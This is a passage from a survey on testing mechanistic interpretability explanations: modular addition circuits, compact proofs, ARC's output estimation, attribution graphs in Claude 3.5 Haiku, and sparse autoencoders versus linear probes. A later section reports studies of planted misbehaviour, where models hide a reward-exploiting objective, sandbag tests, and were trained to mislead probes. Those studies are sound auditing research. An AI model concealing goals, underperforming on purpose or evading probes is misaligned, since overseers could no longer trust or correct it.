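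The experiment used artificial rules and small models, so tools that failed in it might do better on behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training. Zhong and colleagues think real audits would probably be harder, because here the relevant facts were labelled and the rules were simple.

Comparing an explanation's predictions with those made from behaviour alone can also show that a high score means little. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used the output of a small circuit to predict which answers the full model would get wrong. The median AUROC was 0.894, against 0.645 for an ordinary circuit of the same size. But the errors were defined by the difference between the full model's scores for the right and wrong answers, so running the full model would have predicted them perfectly.

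A public contest described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) set a harder problem on stronger models. Entrants had to predict whether a model that had solved an olympiad mathematics problem would still solve it after the problem was changed, for example by giving a triangle new side lengths. In the organisers' trials on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the activations was right in 58% of cases and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right in 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were wide enough that the two methods may not differ in accuracy.

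The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026. The rules let entrants use the probabilities of the model's output tokens as well as its activations, so an entry could win without any explanation of the model's mechanism. Štefánik and colleagues planned about 240 test cases, so a score near 70% would have a margin of error of about six points either way. The true margin is probably wider because those cases come from only 30 problems. An entry would therefore have to score well above the uncertainty classifier to show that using the activations had helped.

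## Can an explanation yield a number with a known error?

Entrants in the olympiad contest have to predict whether a model will be right, which is a yes-or-no question. Physicists usually calculate a number and state how far it may be from the truth. Interpretability researchers have begun to do the same, though only for small networks. (Scaling laws also predict numbers, but they extrapolate from other networks and involve no mechanism.)

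### The network that learned modular addition

One of the most complete mechanistic explanations is of a network that adds numbers as if on a clock face. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 230,000 weights to add two whole numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes over the data it also began to get nearly all the others right, another case of grokking.

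According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds by rotating. The arithmetic is easier to follow with modulus 7. If the numbers 0 to 6 stand evenly around a circle, adding 3 and 5 means turning by 3/7 of a circle and then by 5/7. The total is 8/7, which ends in the same place as 1/7, so the answer is 1. The network does this with sines and cosines:

1. The lookup table converts a into cos(2πa/7) and sin(2πa/7), and does the same for b.
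2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine. This gives the cosine and sine of 2π(a + b)/7.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn back by c, which gives the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/7).

For 3 + 5, the scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
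| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer. With modulus 113, the numbers are much closer together on the circle, and the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, which sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. The score on each circle is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. In the example with modulus 7, adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 2 gives 2 for the right answer and 0.40 for the best wrong answer. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

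On this account, the output weights use only a sine and a cosine at each of five frequencies, so ten patterns should be enough to describe them. The part they miss is under 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The cosine identity also requires its two products to have equal and opposite coefficients. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6 at one frequency, and 60.5 and −65.5 at another. The network has about 1.44 million logits, one for every combination of two inputs and a possible answer. A sum of five cosines, with five fitted strengths, explains 95% of their variation.

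Interventions gave consistent results. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the logits at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

However, Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by inspecting the weights and fitted the five strengths to the logits. Their account does not predict which frequencies another network will use or that 5% should be left unexplained. The 5% therefore measures the quality of a fit and is not an error bar on a prediction. They also measured how well the network would do with only these frequencies at each stage of training. The mechanism formed gradually, mostly before the network improved on unseen pairs, but they could not calculate in advance when the improvement would come.

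Later work showed that the task does not require this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that models without attention can learn algorithms that do not rely on the trigonometric identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method in an image generator that adds numbers presented as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used the account to predict that a network redesigned to have less freedom to memorise would skip the long memorisation phase. The redesigned networks did learn addition faster.

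### Measuring the error of each step

Nanda and colleagues tested the steps of their explanation separately. Errors in separate steps can accumulate, because ten steps that each fail on a different 5% of inputs would together fail on half of them. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore proposed four conditions, which they call axioms. The explanation must be a program with one step for each stage of the network, together with a way to translate activations into the program's values and back. Then, on nearly all inputs:

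- Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps from the start, the program's values match the network's translated activations.
- Component equivalence: the same holds for each single step when it starts from the network's own activations.
- Prefix replaceability: the network gives the same final output if the program replaces all its stages up to some point.
- Component replaceability: the network gives the same final output if the program replaces any one stage.

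A condition's error rate, ε, is the share of inputs on which it fails. Palumbo and colleagues estimate it from a random sample and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the condition holds on all n sampled inputs, this upper limit is about 3/n, or 0.0037% for 80,000 inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues developed the method on a logic problem called 2-SAT. A two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights takes ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and outputs whether any way of setting five variables to true or false satisfies them all. It is right 99.76% of the time. In their explanation, the first layer gathers the two terms of each condition in one place. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the 32 possible settings of the variables, and the network outputs yes if any of these neurons is strongly active.

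Palumbo and colleagues described each neuron in two ways, with a list of the settings that activate it and with a decision tree, which can also include settings that suppress it.

| Step of the program | Disagrees with the activations | Changes the output when it and any earlier steps replace the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the terms of each condition | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Test the settings, using simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
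| Test the settings, using decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple lists describe the neurons much less accurately but preserve the output better, probably because a single active neuron is enough to produce a yes, so mistakes about the others seldom matter. A researcher who checked only the output would have preferred the less accurate description. The low error rates for the output also depend on amplifying the active neurons. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they put the program's values back into the network. Without this amplification, the output changed on 13.5% of inputs with the lists and 24.9% with the trees.

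They then retested the modular addition network and found no failures, which puts ε below 0.034%. But they had to decide when two values count as equal, because sines and cosines vary continuously. For the middle step, they treated two values as equal if both had the same effect on everything later. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the program and the network disagreed on every input.

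That is less damaging than it sounds, because the middle step produces ten numbers, and if each had an even chance of matching, all ten would match on only about one input in a thousand. But the choice of what counts as a match moved the error rate from almost zero to 100%, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that choice. Physicists would call this a systematic error. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a more general framework that also requires an explanation to agree with the network part by part, and that measures the explanation's complexity as well as its faithfulness.

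### Proving a minimum accuracy

A confidence interval comes from a sample, so it can miss rare failures. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove statements that cover every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

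A proof in this method is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a value b, with a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy cannot be lower than b. Gross and colleagues judge a proof by how close b is to the true accuracy and by the length of the calculation. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no calculation, while running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short calculation that still gives a high b.

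The 102 proof strategies use the explanation to different degrees. One relies on how attention combines with the rest of the network. If the network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied sequences made from the same numbers, so there are far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs also group together numbers well below the largest, because the head gives them little attention.

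| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves out. Researchers have to replace the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible, rather than with an average, as in mean ablation.

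Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. When y is small the terms are 0 and 10, and when y is large they are 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. Adding the separate worst cases for each term gives 0, although no value of y makes both terms 0. If the researchers know that the second term depends on almost nothing except y, they can add its average for each y to the first term before looking for the worst case, and they get 10. Using this fact about the mechanism raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

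More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. In networks where this assumption was closer to the truth, the proven accuracy was higher, even for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

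The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which consists of a simple main pattern and a small remainder that looks random. In the real network the remainders mostly cancel, but nobody has a short argument that they must. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is usually about 10, but in the worst case it is 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

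Later studies produced useful guarantees for modular addition and for some of the networks that combine permutations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bottleneck for larger models has been writing the proofs by hand. The paper discusses deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features extend across several layers. This could save labour, but a crosscoder also leaves some of the network's activity unexplained, and a proof would still have to assume the worst case for that part.

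### Estimating an average from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their study, now takes this approach. Its researchers want to calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on sample inputs, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

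Sampling is hard to beat because its mean squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples, for any network. But it is nearly useless for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

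ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. A statistician would conclude that its average output is close to 1. ARC's method doesn't allow that conclusion until the weights provide a reason to expect the same result on the other inputs.

The most advanced results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made only of MLP layers, with normally distributed random inputs. Consider a neuron that adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, where the inputs are independent and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of the sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the sum has the same distribution as each input. Its average after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating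 this average from a thousand random samples would give a typical error of about 0.018.

In later layers the neurons' inputs are no longer independent or bell-shaped, so the algorithm tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first are the averages, variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. If the network is n neurons wide and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error should shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Each added order, like each further term in the series for the electron's magnetism, takes more work to calculate and should correct a smaller error.

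The researchers compared these estimates with the averages from 17 billion random inputs. At a width of 256 and for the same number of arithmetic operations, their best algorithms had about a thousandth of the mean squared error of sampling with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Even with equal operation counts, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

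The algorithms did especially well on rare events. One estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

ARC has also announced a public contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest networks have 32 layers of 256 neurons, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*. They are four times as deep as the networks on which the published algorithms began to fall behind sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods ARC has developed for other random problems, including estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true.

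### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

A network with random weights has not learned anything. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for such networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC's researchers think the algorithm will need advice, gathered during training, about which high-order cumulants to track.

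ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, shows how hard it is to get a number with a known error from an explanation. One family of networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest that ARC describes has 10 weights and takes a list of two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network in effect compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers calculated from the weights.

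In four of the regions, the sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹. The researchers used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. They derived a number from the mechanism and a measurement confirmed it, much as physicists do.

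ARC also asks whether an explanation is short enough to count as full understanding. Its researchers measure length by adding up, in bits, the surprising facts that the explanation relies on. Checking whether a weight is positive adds 1 bit, and finding that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ adds 11. The total here is about 40 bits, which is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. This standard rules out explanations of larger networks that list every region, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

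The next network has 32 weights, finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers can estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling can, and they think they more or less understand it. They have not matched sampling on a larger network, which has 432 weights, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, and used the idea to build a better network by hand. But most of the other neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not control the errors in their approximations. They would consider matching sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough".

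### Comparison with a physicist's error bar

| Method | Size of network | Meaning of the stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Trained transformer, about 400,000 weights | A limit, with 95% confidence, on how often a step fails |
| Compact proofs | Trained transformers, about 8,300 weights | A minimum accuracy that is certain |
| Estimates for random networks | Four hidden layers, about 330,000 weights | Average squared error over many random networks |
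| Estimates for trained networks | 32 weights | Average squared error over copies with noise added to the weights |

A proof is more secure than an error bar in physics because a correct proof cannot leave out a source of error. The OPERA physicists' error bar left out the effect of a loose cable. But a proof's margin is much wider, because it has to allow for every error pushing in the same direction. The Fermilab physicists' total uncertainty would have been 336 parts per billion instead of 139 if they had made that assumption and added the uncertainties. They could justify the smaller figure because most of the errors have separate physical causes. Researchers have no comparable reason to treat the unexplained parts of a trained network as independent, since training adjusted all of them together.

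ARC's estimates are closer to a theorist's calculation that leaves out small terms. The researchers can show that the omitted terms are small on average for random networks, but they cannot show this for a particular trained network. One of them warns that an estimator based on heuristic assumptions "could have terrible performance" if those assumptions are wrong. The same researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a network and use it to correct an estimate.

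Both methods also need a precise definition of the inputs. This is easy to give for four random numbers, but nobody has one for the requests people send to an assistant. ARC's researchers would accept learning about the inputs from samples, as long as they analysed the network itself mechanistically.

Sampling is enough to measure ordinary accuracy. Running 10,000 random inputs through one of Gross and colleagues' transformers would typically measure its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, far closer than the best short proof. The proof is more useful as a test of the explanation. A number calculated from the mechanism would be most valuable for failures too rare to appear in any sample. Work on such failures in trained language models is at an early stage. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers.

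## How well have explanations of the largest models been tested?

Gross and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy for transformers with about 8,300 weights. Large language models have billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can use an account of such a model's mechanism to calculate how well it will perform. Researchers who look inside these models usually attempt something narrower, such as tracing how a model produced one answer or searching it for one kind of problem.

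### Attribution graphs

The best-known attempt to trace how a model produces single answers is Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation through a replacement model rather than Haiku's own neurons. In the replacement model, 30 million learned features substitute for the MLPs. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

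The replacement is a rough copy. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, built one for a smaller model with 18 layers, and it chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore correct the copy for that prompt by adding an error term wherever it departs from the original:

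MLP output = sum of the features' contributions + error

They also take the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but only because of the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

With the errors and attention patterns fixed, the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Suppose a feature that raises the logit of "Austin" receives 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.5 from features that promote the names of capitals, and 0.5 from error terms. An eighth of its input is unexplained. The researchers delete the parts of the graph that contribute little and manually group features with similar meanings.

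One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". According to the graph, the model partly relies on a memorised answer and partly works out first that the state is Texas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Features for Dallas also promote "Austin" directly.

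The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activation to a negative multiple of the normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

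This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because each group of features had to affect some groups and not others. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed the groups and their labels before measuring the effects. But the graph predicted which activations would fall, not by how much. Some of the predictions could not fail, because the interventions hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects in those layers automatically agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Even in those tests, they could adjust the strength of an intervention, and some swaps that introduced a place other than a US state needed a stronger one.

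A second example is more persuasive in one respect, because the graph contradicted the researchers' expectations. They gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending with "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" at the line break changed the prediction for the last word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

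"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. The researchers describe them as existence proofs and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the researchers decided for themselves what counted as satisfying, the quarter is not a success rate in the physicist's sense.

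The graphs treat attention patterns as given. In a later study of line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, explained what several attention heads do and correctly predicted that the symbol "@@" would disrupt them. Other researchers have gone back to tracing circuits through a model's own neurons. This removes the error terms, but it only helps if people can understand the neurons.

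### A blind search for a hidden objective

Lindsey and colleagues knew which answer they were trying to explain, but an auditor checking a model for dangerous tendencies may not know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a secret objective and having other researchers try to find it.

Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as a human judge would. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described 52 invented mistakes, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these mistakes and not to reveal this when asked. The model also exploited mistakes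 it had only read about in the documents and had not been trained to exploit. It had apparently acquired a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly.

Four teams tried to find the objective of a model that Marks and colleagues had trained, without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. Physicists at LIGO tested themselves in a similar way in 2010, when a few of them secretly added a fake gravitational-wave signal to the data. The others detected the signal and wrote a paper about it before they learned it was fake.

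The audit shows that people can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence that interpretability made the difference. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and some of the training documents openly described the mistakes. In a follow-up comparison of auditing methods, a simple search of the training data by meaning worked well as an alternative to the sparse autoencoder. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was also effective, because that text included information missing from its replies as the assistant. The audit also had only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access.

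Lindsey and colleagues later traced a version of the same model, but they already knew its objective. They found features that represented the reward models' mistakes and were active whenever the model took the role of the assistant.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one could, while an opposing team tried to defeat them. That team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the auditors could not reliably identify which ones. Behavioural tests failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker model well. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, were more promising, but the opposing team had trained the models to behave in ways that misled the probes when the auditors used them in the obvious way.

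The auditors recovered the hidden abilities most consistently by training the models further, and a single correct example of the task was enough. This training requires no understanding of the mechanism. It also sometimes improved the ordinary models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

*AuditBench* (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which examined 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. Interpretability tools could help, but the agent did best with tools that used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that had worked well when tested alone did not improve the agent's investigations. Similarly, in Zhong and colleagues' experiment with hidden decision rules, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing added nothing reliable to the evidence from behaviour.

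In all these studies, researchers planted the problems in the models, usually with a short period of extra training. A planted problem may be easier to find than one that develops over all of training, because the extra training may leave obvious traces. It may also be harder to find, if the researchers took unusual care to hide it.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Simple alternatives have also done well against sparse autoencoders outside audits. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set. They compared ordinary linear probes, which can use all the activations, with probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features.

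The ordinary probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one feature could not fit even the training examples well. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training examples and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of this gap.

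The result on unfamiliar prompts is the most damaging. If an autoencoder's features are the concepts the model itself uses, a detector built from the right few features should carry over to new situations better than a linear probe, which can exploit any accidental pattern in the training data. Instead, the linear probe carried over better. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes take little compute and work very well. Their team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, which fits the more pragmatic programme it has since adopted.

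Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covered 113 classification datasets rather than one task. They chose four conditions in which a good list of concepts should help: very small training sets, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and training data that differed from the test data. In each condition, logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average than probes on sparse autoencoder features.

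A method that is worse on average can still be the best one for some datasets, so Kantamneni and colleagues picked a method separately for each dataset by its performance on held-out examples. They did this first with ordinary methods alone and then with sparse autoencoder probes added to the choices. Adding the probes gave no consistent improvement, although they were sometimes the best method on an individual dataset.

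They also reconsidered some apparent successes. Sparse autoencoders can reveal faulty labels in a dataset, as the feature that judged the acceptability of sentences better than a benchmark's official labels did. They can also reveal accidental correlations in the data, but simple methods revealed both kinds of problem too. Earlier papers had reported that sparse autoencoders could remove bias from a classifier or stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns used to search text), but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each paper studied one example, and that some compared it with stronger alternatives than others did.

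In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, members of the group write that promising results "initially tricked" them several times, and that the advantage of sparse autoencoders disappeared whenever they found a strong enough method to compare with. Their negative result is more credible because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, so any unconscious bias should have favored a positive result.

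The main reply is that these are the wrong tasks. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be worse at acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Smith and colleagues knew they were looking for harmful intent and had labelled examples of it, both of which a linear probe requires. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a target concept or labelled examples, so it might suggest a concept nobody had thought to label.

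The distinction is reasonable and fits most of the results, but it does not help someone who wants to show that a model lacks some dangerous tendency. When Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data, three of the four designs recovered less than a tenth of the true features. If recovery is similarly low in real models, failing to find a feature is very little evidence that the model lacks the concept.

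The success of linear probes does not confirm a mechanistic explanation. A probe can show that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but not how the model computes or uses that information.

### The argument that neurons are already legible

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, was much more optimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had misread their early evidence about neurons. It says that most neurons do one thing or several closely related things, so researchers can study a network directly.

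Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network that Cammarata had worked on at OpenAI. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both.

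In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They hypothesized that the network stored the feature in that combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata has since looked for such later neurons and reports that there are none. He knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained the network with later improvements in design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition is how a network copes with too few neurons, those neurons should have combined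 unrelated things.

This experiment is useful because the two explanations predict different results, but its implications for language models are less clear. Superposition occurs in some small networks that researchers have built to study it. The open question is how common it is in other networks, and an experiment on one family of image networks cannot show that.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's range separately and calls them poles. About 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. He did not yet understand 2% to 4% of them. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure. The two results are not directly comparable because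 the models, tools and criteria differed.

The criterion for calling a neuron's jobs related matters most. Cammarata explains many apparently unrelated jobs by what he calls recursive generalization, in which new uses of a neuron develop from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained neuron might call these uses unrelated. But someone ingenious enough could link almost any two uses by a chain of associations, and an explanation that allows any chain would be impossible to refute. Watching the uses appear in order during training is a good safeguard against inventing such chains, and Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked. He also warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds and are only a rough guide.

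Even at face value, the results leave a lot unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, and 2% to 4% of those is 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), has more systematic tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents experiment on the neurons of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and describe what each neuron does.

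| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations | The model's prediction error rises by 2.9% |
| Use a description to predict whether a neuron will respond to a passage | 95% correct, when the alternative is random text |
| Use a description to simulate a neuron's strong activations, token by token | Undoes 73% of the reparable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Write text that should activate a neuron | Stronger activations than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

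The 95% figure is the least informative of these. Random text seldom relates to a given neuron's subject, so even a vague description should usually be enough to tell the difference. Heap and colleagues also found that features from untrained networks can pass tests of this kind.

The simulation is more demanding, because it has to give the right activation strength at each token and Tigges and colleagues measure its effect on the model. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the model's loss by 0.010, and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of this. A score of 73% would then mean that the simulated activations undo about 0.006. The figure applies only to strong activations, but these account for most of a neuron's influence. The fourth test is also a good one, because a description that only summarised the examples in the 10 billion tokens would be little help in exceeding them all.

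Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a partly similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons were mostly related to the fact, but no single neuron contained it.

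Critics doubt that any of this amounts to understanding a model. According to the news report, Christopher Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function he can describe, whereas Hilton seems to mean the share of the model's computation that anyone can explain. These can differ widely even in a small network. ARC's researchers could describe several neurons in their network with 432 weights but still could not match sampling. A large model may have millions of neurons that are easy to describe but interact in ways nobody can follow. The Goodfire results are progress on the descriptions. A test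 of whether such descriptions explain the model's computation would be to use them, together with the connections between the neurons, to predict the model's answers to new prompts better than someone who knows only its past answers.

### Can internal evidence rule out misalignment?

Looking inside a model would help developers most when its behaviour is a poor guide, for example because it behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model is misaligned if it has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments for one of its main claims, that the company's models are very unlikely to have misalignment that is severe, present in most situations and still unknown.

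| Basis of the argument | Conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| An assessment of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

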